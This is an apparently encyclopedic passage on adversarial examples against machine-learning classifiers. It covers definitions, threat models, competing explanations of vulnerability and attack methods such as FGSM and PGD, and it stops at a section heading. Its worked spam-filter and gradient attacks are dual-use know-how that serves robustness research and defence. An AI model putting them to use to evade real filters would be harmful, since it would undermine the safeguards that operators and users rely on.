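# Adversarial examples as an integrity threat to machine-learning classifiers, and robustness evaluation before deployment

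## Classifiers, errors and manipulated inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it, even though its correct label has not changed. A spammer can make one by adding harmless words to an advertisement until the mail filter lets it through. A researcher can change the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice and cause an image classifier to label it an ostrich. Classifiers now filter mail and check faces at doors, where some of the people who supply the inputs stand to gain from a wrong label.

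A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set. Almost all classifiers choose the label by computing scores. With many labels, the classifier computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. With two labels, it can compare a single score with a threshold. Training sets the numbers inside the function, called weights, using examples with known labels. The loss is a number that measures how poorly the scores fit the correct label. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss, or a score, would change with a small adjustment to each weight or each part of the input. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can leave the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input to find changes to the input that increase the loss.

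### Accidental error and manipulation

Developers usually report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. This average predicts performance in use only if later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs and each is drawn independently of the others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out that an attacker breaks both parts of that assumption. The attacker can send inputs that the ordinary source would hardly ever produce, and can also find a single mistake and send it repeatedly. If a spam filter is right on 99% of messages, a spammer who finds one message it gets wrong can send that message a million times, and the filter will be wrong every time.

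Random damage is also a poor stand-in for manipulation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.64%. With pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the images they distorted, but changes computed against that network, with an average size of only 0.058, made it misclassify every image. In another comparison, 51% of digits were still classified correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Inputs that fool such a network are rare enough that random noise seldom produces them, but easy to find by searching.

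### Integrity, availability and privacy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on predictive models by what the attacker damages. An availability breakdown keeps other people from using the system promptly and reliably. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. An integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs an attacker wants instead of correct ones. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) add that an integrity violation leaves normal operation intact. When an attacker gets a message past a spam filter, for example, everyone else's mail still arrives as before, so the operator may have no reason to check for an attack.

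An attacker can violate integrity before or after training ends. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the inputs to the finished model. Poisoning happens earlier and corrupts the training data (or, in some settings, the model's parameters) so that the model learns the wrong thing. Poisoning can also serve goals other than violating integrity. For example, a spammer who gets junk mail full of everyday words into a filter's training data may teach it to block so much ordinary mail that users switch it off, which is an availability breakdown. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, so the model has not been tampered with and still works as its developer built it.

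### A spam filter, worked through

A simple spam filter might store one weight per word, add up the weights of the words in a message and block the message if the total is above 0. "Prize" has a weight of +2.0 and "click" has +1.5, so an advertisement containing both scores 3.5 and is blocked. The spammer adds a line containing "meeting" (−1.2), "minutes" (−0.9) and "agenda" (−1.6). The total drops to 2.3, then 1.4, then −0.2, and the message passes. The recipient still gets the advertisement, so the correct label is still "spam". The spammer needs all three words, because even without "minutes", the weakest of them, the total would be 0.7. For a simple sum like this one, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, so anyone who can read the list knows which words to add.

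In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied two real filters that reduce to word weights and a threshold. In one of them, a naive Bayes filter, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. With natural logarithms, a weight of +2.0 means that the word is about 7.4 times as common in spam, and −1.2 means that it is about 3.3 times as common in legitimate mail. These weights describe ordinary mail accurately, but they stop being good evidence of whether a message is spam once the sender picks words for their weights.

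The other filter used maximum entropy, a method that fits the weights directly to telling the two kinds of mail apart. Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, and set the thresholds so that each blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam, which made it clearly better by the ordinary measure. But it gave some words very large negative weights. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed to add only nine words to get half of the blocked spam past it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. Finding the best words took more than 60,000 test messages for either filter.

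The more accurate filter was weaker against one attacker and stronger against another, and nobody could have predicted either result from the accuracy figures. An attacker who had to guess good words from public collections of text needed 149 of them against the maximum-entropy filter and 112 against naive Bayes.

### The formal definition

Write f for the classifier, x for an original input and y for its correct label. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example for x if

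‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

provided that y is also the correct label of x′. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, a 2026 paper, uses essentially this formula and leaves the proviso about the correct label implicit, as most papers do. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x′) = t, for a wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand. With two labels there is no difference. At a door with face recognition there is a large one, because an intruder gains nothing by passing for a stranger who has no access either.

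The bars ‖ ‖ stand for a distance, and two are common:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)².

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances can rank the same two changes differently. In a digit image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black (0) to white (1) gives a distance of 1 on both. Brightening the whole image is therefore the smaller change by ℓ∞ but the larger by ℓ2, so a perturbation budget is meaningful only if the tester specifies which distance it uses.

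Neither distance matches human perception very well. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of an image shifted sideways by one pixel. A viewer would barely notice the shift, but it is a large change by any distance in this family. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) acknowledges this but still uses ℓ∞, as the most popular substitute for similarity, which is hard to define rigorously.

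Given a distance and a budget, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack within that budget. The attacker may leave an input unchanged, so any input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as an error, and robust accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy. The attack must be stated because it is a search for the most damaging change, and the search can miss that change. Gilmer and colleagues warn that the measured figure may then overstate the classifier's robustness, and that a better search would lower it.

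### Two hard cases

The formula assumes that x′ is close to an original input x, but sometimes there is no original. In 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images to evade text-only filters, and they made some of those images from scratch. Goodfellow prefers a definition that covers such cases, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) keeps this broad meaning and calls examples built from a harmless sample "grounded".

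The broad meaning of "adversarial example" is the better one for security. Image spam has a correct label, is made to get a different one, and does the same harm as a doctored message. But robust accuracy covers only altered copies of test inputs, so a classifier can score well on it and still be vulnerable to inputs made from scratch, such as image spam. Pure static differs from image spam because it has no correct digit for a digit classifier to miss, even if the classifier calls it a "3". *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives nonsensical inputs their own label and requires the original and the altered input to share a meaningful one.

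The other difficulty is a change that alters the correct label. Adding a stroke to a handwritten 4 can turn it into a 9. A classifier that then answers "9" is right, but the formula without its proviso counts this as an error because it compares the answer with the old label. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three common tests, which compare the new answer with the classifier's old answer, with the correct label of the original, or with the correct label of the altered input. Only the third handles the redrawn 4 correctly, but researchers can seldom use it because nobody has labelled the altered input. According to *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), the choice of test doesn't matter when the change preserves the correct label and the classifier was right about the original.

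In practice, a robustness test depends on a perturbation budget too small to change the true label. Goodfellow shows why the choice of distance matters. Among the standard handwritten digits, one 4 and one 9 are only 2.83 apart in ℓ2. A 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 on every pixel is still a 4, but it is 4.8 from its original. An ℓ2 budget large enough to include the noisy 4 is therefore also large enough to turn some 4s into 9s. In ℓ∞, the noisy copy is only 0.3 from its original, while the nearest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart. Goodfellow concludes that the budget, ε, should be as large as possible without changing the label. The budget lets a test apply a known label to nearby inputs that nobody has labelled, though many readers mistake it for a limit on what people can see.

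### Threat models

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) organised its attacks under these headings, and the NIST vocabulary still uses much the same ones.

The attacker's goal includes whether the attack is targeted or untargeted, and how far past the threshold the attacker wants to push the score. The spam message above got through at −0.2, but the filter would block it again if the operator lowered the threshold to −0.5. Biggio and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who tries to push the score as far down as the limits allow.

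A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including any defences around it. Most real attackers know less, but testers assume full knowledge to learn the worst case. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and may or may not be able to send inputs and see the answers. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for quite different amounts of access, so the term needs defining each time. An attacker without access to the model can also gather similar data, train a surrogate model and prepare the attack on that.

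Laboratory tests and real attacks differ most in the attacker's abilities. A budget in ℓ∞ or ℓ2 is one way to limit the attacker, but Gilmer and colleagues argue that it seldom matches the limits real attackers face. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can visibly crop the picture, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. A malware author can change the program in any way that preserves its malicious function. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to the camera that might unlock it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case.

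Goodfellow largely agrees, and calls the small-budget test a toy game for basic research, though one that defenders have found extremely hard to win. Still, a classifier that fails the test will also fail against any attacker who can make the same changes and others, while passing gives little evidence of how it will perform against an attacker who can do something else.

### Early history

Spammers were already evading filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones before researchers had a theory of it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described these tactics and worked out how a spammer who fully understood a filter could get a message past it with the least effort. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) showed how an attacker without that knowledge could learn enough by sending queries. Both papers studied filters that add up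 weights. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade more complex classifiers, including neural networks, in tests on malicious PDF files. Szegedy and colleagues independently did something similar to image classifiers that year, and their paper introduced the term "adversarial examples", coined by co-author Goodfellow. The paper drew so much attention that many later papers date the field from 2014, a mistake that Biggio and Roli set out to correct. Linear classifiers have the same problem, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out, but many readers took it for a flaw peculiar to deep networks.

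## Mathematical explanations of why small changes alter the answer

The spammer in the example above had three useful words to add, while an attacker with an image has thousands of pixels to adjust. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that the number of adjustable inputs alone can make a classifier fragile. Other researchers have since looked for the cause in the training data, the way networks store information, and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, but they have not agreed on one explanation.

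### Many small changes in one sum

Take a classifier with two labels whose score is w·x + b: it multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Suppose that the image has 10,000 pixels, that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the budget is ε = 0.01 in ℓ∞. A change η to the image moves the score by w·η = Σwᵢηᵢ. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker moves each pixel by the full 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive and equal to ε|wᵢ|, and the total is

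ε‖w‖₁ = 0.01 × (10,000 × 0.01) = 1.0,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01. The terms mostly cancel, and their total is zero on average. The variances of independent terms add up, so the typical size of the total (its standard deviation) is

ε‖w‖₂ = 0.01 × √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 0.01.

Both changes move every pixel by the same amount, but the attacker's change moves the score 100 times as far. If the weights all have equal magnitude, this ratio is √n for an image of n pixels, so it grows with image size. This is why random noise had so little effect on the digit classifier described earlier, while smaller computed changes fooled it every time.

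A shift of 1.0 changes the label only if the score was within 1.0 of the threshold. In a test on real digits, the error rate of a linear classifier distinguishing 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25.

Designers often build deep networks, which are nonlinear, from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Close to a given image, the gradient can therefore stand in for w, and the worst change raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested this with a single step along the signs of the gradient, which made one network misclassify 89.4% of digits. With random noise added during training, the error was still 86.2%, which fits the argument because random noise almost never lines up with the gradient.

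*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear explanation more directly. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. The explanation seems to require that an image and its adversarial version share a region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the networks are more non-linear along the attack direction than along random directions. It concludes that the linear explanation is false. The results do refute the literal version, but a one-step attack can still work when the gradient changes from region to region, as long as the gradient's direction stays roughly the same.

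*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) bases a proof on this weaker condition. Suppose a score is at most a in absolute value, its gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length is then at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C moves the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the label flips. The paper shows that all three conditions hold with high probability for convolutional networks, a common design for images, when the weights are random. For typical inputs, the required distance is on the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. With 10,000 values, that is about 1% of the input's length, times a constant that the theorem does not specify.

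The proof requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen much, and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover the widely used ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero). It also concerns untrained networks, and trained ones may behave differently. Still, the result shows that adversarial examples can exist before a network has learned anything from data.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

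Training might still add to the problem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that ordinary data contains patterns that predict the label well but that tiny changes can reverse. The paper defines a feature as any function g that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive, so the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. Training for accuracy rewards both kinds because the loss does not distinguish them.

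To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

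When the wrong classes were random, the new model labelled 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a model trained normally and 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the new model scored 87.9% and the normally trained one 96.6%. Only the perturbation connected the pictures of dogs and ships to the label "cat", so the model must have learned something true about cats from the perturbations.

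The perturbations in the first version of the experiment might have carried a little visible information about the new class, and a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh found a small leak of this kind. A second version handles this problem better by giving every class a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs are labeled cats, for example. A model that relied on the visible features of dogs would then misclassify every test dog as a cat. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet, which is hard to explain unless the perturbations carried predictive patterns.

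It is less clear what those patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

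Not all adversarial examples depend on non-robust features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not, and models trained on them learned nothing that carried over to ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist, but claim that useful non-robust features are enough for adversarial examples to persist unless training discourages their use.

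### More features than dimensions

Another explanation starts inside the network. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer passes on. (The word "feature" therefore means something different here.) If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the layer holds the sum h = Σaᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, the next layer takes the dot product with vⱼ:

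vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the wanted strength, since vⱼ·vⱼ = 1. The rest is interference, which disappears if all the directions are perpendicular. But a layer with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. Storing more than m features is called superposition, and it forces some of the directions to overlap.

With three features in two dimensions, for example, the directions can be 120° apart. Each pair then has a dot product of −½, and reading feature 1 gives a₁ − ½(a₂ + a₃). If only feature 1 is active, the reading is correct. If an attacker raises each of the other two by 0.4, the reading falls by 0.4 even though feature 1 has not changed. A large layer has smaller overlaps but many more of them. If 200 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, raising each one by 0.1 shifts the reading by 1.0, because small changes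 add up as they do with the pixels. Ordinary inputs distort the reading only a little because they activate few features at a time.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability more than tripled in small artificial networks as superposition formed. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) worked out which direction an attack should take. In its artificial task, a network receives several groups of numbers and must identify the group with the largest total. The correct answer can be recalculated after any change, so it is always clear whether an altered input has kept its label. A linear network must pass the numbers through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are groups. If W is the matrix that maps the input to this layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the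 network computes the scores of classes j and k, the most effective change of a given ℓ2 size points along Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the changes found by projected gradient descent, a standard iterative attack. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions.

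This close match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network and would hold without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also notes that the attack formula alone does not identify superposition as the source. A control experiment is more persuasive because 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when the layer had as many dimensions as classes.

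The results for image classifiers are mixed. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether overlaps between class directions in the last layer predict which other classes' scores an attack will disturb. When CIFAR-10's ten classes were compressed into two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) had a similar effect to compression. Interference from overlaps in the last layer therefore explains a lot about compressed classifiers but rather little about the ten-dimensional one, although earlier layers may have interference of their own.

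Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the causal link between superposition and vulnerability in both directions. In toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 units, more superposition led to more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to split a layer's activations into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust models more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the 2026 review notes that they did not test for confounding factors.

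*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) connects this work with non-robust features. Elimadi built data with 30 strong features (multiplied by 6) and 70 weak ones (multiplied by 0.2), and counted the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four settings he tried, including two at which ordinary training kept every feature. With fewer features to store, the network needed less superposition.

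The data was built in a way that made this result likely. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 1, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2, so an attacker could overwhelm any weak feature. The network's task was also to reproduce its input, so the features did not have to predict a label, although the definition by Ilyas and colleagues requires this.

### Errors are never far away on a sphere

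The explanations so far blame something about the model or the data it learned from. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a case in which the number of dimensions is enough. Their data consists of random points on two spheres with the same centre, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They proved that for any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

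Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

The proof depends on how far a classifier's errors can be from all other points. An older theorem in geometry shows that they are farthest away when they all lie in one round cap at a pole. But in many dimensions, almost the whole surface of a sphere lies close to its equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so a cap holding 1% of the surface starts only 2.33/√n above the equator. In 500 dimensions that is about 0.10, while two random points are typically about 1.4 apart.

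Networks trained on this task came close to the limit. One made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. The theorem still allows robustness, because a classifier without errors has no adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues obtained such a classifier by training a network of a suitable form on unlimited data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres.

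Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues studied handwritten digits, which vary much more in some directions than in others. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay an average distance of 6.59 away. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors an average of 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a classifier to be much more robust than this network at the same accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, and probably not a full explanation of practical adversarial examples.

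A newer geometric explanation concerns the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. By the same measure, real photographs of a class extend in about 10. A set that extends in so many dimensions passes close to every image, so a small change can move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy.

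The high measured dimension may partly result from the vulnerability it is meant to explain. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each set by starting from random noise and altering it until the network was 90% confident. If small alterations are enough to reach that confidence, the samples will still be mostly noise, which extends in every dimension.

### A provable conflict between accuracy and robustness

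In the sphere problem, a more accurate classifier can also be more robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs data for which a more accurate classifier is less robust. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of only 0.01. The sign of that average matches the label more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

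An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η = 0.06 changes that average from +0.03 to −0.03, so it predicts the wrong label as reliably as it had predicted the right one. The same shift barely changes the strong feature, which is +1 or −1. The theorem applies to every classifier for this data. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

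The 19% figure follows from how often the classifier can follow the strong feature when the weak ones contradict it. On ordinary inputs the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, and the weak ones then usually contradict it. A classifier with 1% error can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases. After the attack, the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right look exactly like these cases, so the classifier follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs.

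More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the data's distribution. But the conflict arises only if no robust feature is right more than 95% of the time and the attacker's budget is large enough to reverse all the weak features. Nobody knows whether photographs meet the first condition. People recognise objects accurately and robustly, which suggests that photographs don't, although Tsipras and colleagues note that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still finds a fragile one.

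*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error, for any data, into the ordinary error and the boundary error. The boundary error comes from inputs that the classifier gets right but that a change within the perturbation budget can turn into mistakes. The split identifies two errors that a defender can trade against each other, but it does not show that a trade-off is unavoidable. Adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on clean inputs somewhat, but that could reflect the training method as well as the data.

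### Why an example made for one model fools another

An attack prepared on a surrogate model works on the target if the change also raises the target's loss. Under the linear account, this should be common, because the change only has to point broadly along the target's gradient. Models trained for the same task also tend to learn similar weights. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, when a deep network and a linear classifier both got an adversarial digit wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a much less linear model.

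Ilyas and colleagues attribute the similarity to the data, since models trained on the same kind of images will learn the same non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the relabelled images described above. Adversarial examples from the original classifier most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. Other models learned nothing from Nakkiran's examples, which also did not transfer.

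Under the superposition explanation, two networks have the same best attacks if one's feature directions are a rotation of the other's, because all the dot products between the directions are then equal. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs were correlated during training, because features that often occur together restrict how a network can arrange its directions. With uncorrelated inputs, networks that started from different random weights learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. With correlations across all classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. These figures come from the artificial task, so they show that shared geometry can produce transfer, but not how much transfer between real classifiers it explains.

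### Compatible and competing claims

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not why a classifier is sensitive in one direction and not another. The accounts based on data and on superposition can both help explain this, and they may describe the same thing. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations in the relabelling experiment carried interfering combinations of useful features. If so, the experiment is not evidence for one account over the other.

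The accounts compete when one is presented as the main cause. Gorton and Lewis seriously consider that superposition may be the main cause, while Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient. The narrower claim is better supported, because the averaging classifier in the example by Tsipras and colleagues computes a single score and so has no superposition, yet is still defenceless. Learned non-robust features are not necessary either, since Daniely and Mehalel found adversarial examples in untrained networks. The choice of account matters to a defender because each implies a different remedy: removing fragile patterns from the data, giving the network more room, or reducing its remaining errors.

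For a particular classifier, theory gives an exact answer only in simple cases. In the 10,000-pixel example, ‖w‖₁ is 100, so no change of less than 0.008 per pixel can alter the label of an image with a score of 0.8, but a larger one can. A deep network's gradient changes as the input changes, so dividing the score by the gradient's norm gives only an estimate. The theorems do not give an exact answer either, because they depend on facts that nobody knows for photographs or malware, such as the true distribution of the inputs or the reliability of the best robust feature. To find out whether a change within a given limit will make a network mislabel an image, a tester has to search for such a change or prove that none exists.

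## Laboratory attacks: how adversarial examples are found

Searching for an adversarial example usually costs far less than proving that none exists, so most measurements of robustness come from searches. Researchers set up the search in one of two ways. A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging change δ of a permitted size:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

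minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

In both cases x + δ must be a valid input, so the pixels of an image must stay between 0 and 1. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into these two families. A fixed-budget attack succeeds or fails at one value of ε, while a minimum-norm attack returns a distance for every input. If the distances for four images are 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.20, the tester can calculate a robust accuracy of 75% at a budget of 0.03 and 25% at a budget of 0.1 without rerunning the attack.

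Attackers search with the loss because it rises or falls a little with every small change to the input, which lets them work out which direction to move. They can't do this with the label, since it stays the same until the input crosses a decision boundary.

### A straight boundary

Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 from two numbers and gives the correct label when the score is above 0. At (0.6, 0.5) the score is 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.3. The gradient is (2, −1), so the attacker can lower the score by reducing x₁ and raising x₂. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, each number can change by at most 0.2, so the attacker lowers the score most by moving the input to (0.4, 0.7). The score there is 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.4 = −0.3, and the label is wrong.

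The minimum-norm problem is just as simple to solve. An ℓ∞ change of size d lowers the score by at most (2 + 1)d, so reaching 0 takes d = 0.3/3 = 0.1. The resulting point, (0.5, 0.6), lies exactly on the boundary, and any further step in the same direction changes the label. In ℓ2, the shortest path to the boundary is parallel to the gradient and ends at (0.48, 0.56), a distance of 0.3/√5 ≈ 0.134.

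### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats any network as if it were linear. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The attacker then clips any pixel outside the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to reduce that loss. Either version takes one forward pass through the network to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

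*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers, so its operator could not have caught the errors by looking for low-confidence answers. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), point out that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change.

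FGSM can also miss adversarial examples well inside its budget. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the classifier's margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, is |x − 0.1| − 0.05. The classifier is wrong where the margin is negative, which is between x = 0.05 and x = 0.15. At the starting point, x = 0, the margin is 0.05 and falls as x increases, so FGSM with a budget of 0.3 moves right by the full 0.3. It skips the region of errors and fails, ending at a margin of 0.15, which is larger than at the start. A step of 0.1 in the same direction would have reached a margin of −0.05, where the classifier is wrong.

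### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which calls it the standard attack for testing defences, gives the rule for an ℓ∞ budget as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the input back within the budget. If a pixel started at 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, a step that takes it to 0.54 ends at 0.53. (The method climbs the loss, and the word "descent" comes from treating this as descending the loss with its sign reversed.)

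On the curved example, PGD succeeds immediately with a step of 0.1 but never with a step of 0.2. The larger step takes it from 0 to 0.2, where the margin is again 0.05 but now decreases to the left, so the next step leads back to 0 and the search alternates between the two points indefinitely. Testers who choose a poor fixed step size can therefore run thousands of steps without finding an adversarial example that exists.

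They can also start the search from several random points within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this to test whether PGD was missing inputs with much higher loss. For each of a handful of images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network that resisted PGD would resist all such attacks.

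The conjecture has held up fairly well for the group's own networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked the group's CIFAR-10 network with a stronger mix of methods and lowered its robust accuracy by only 3 percentage points, to 44.0%. PGD missed almost all adversarial examples on some other networks.

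### The Carlini-Wagner objective

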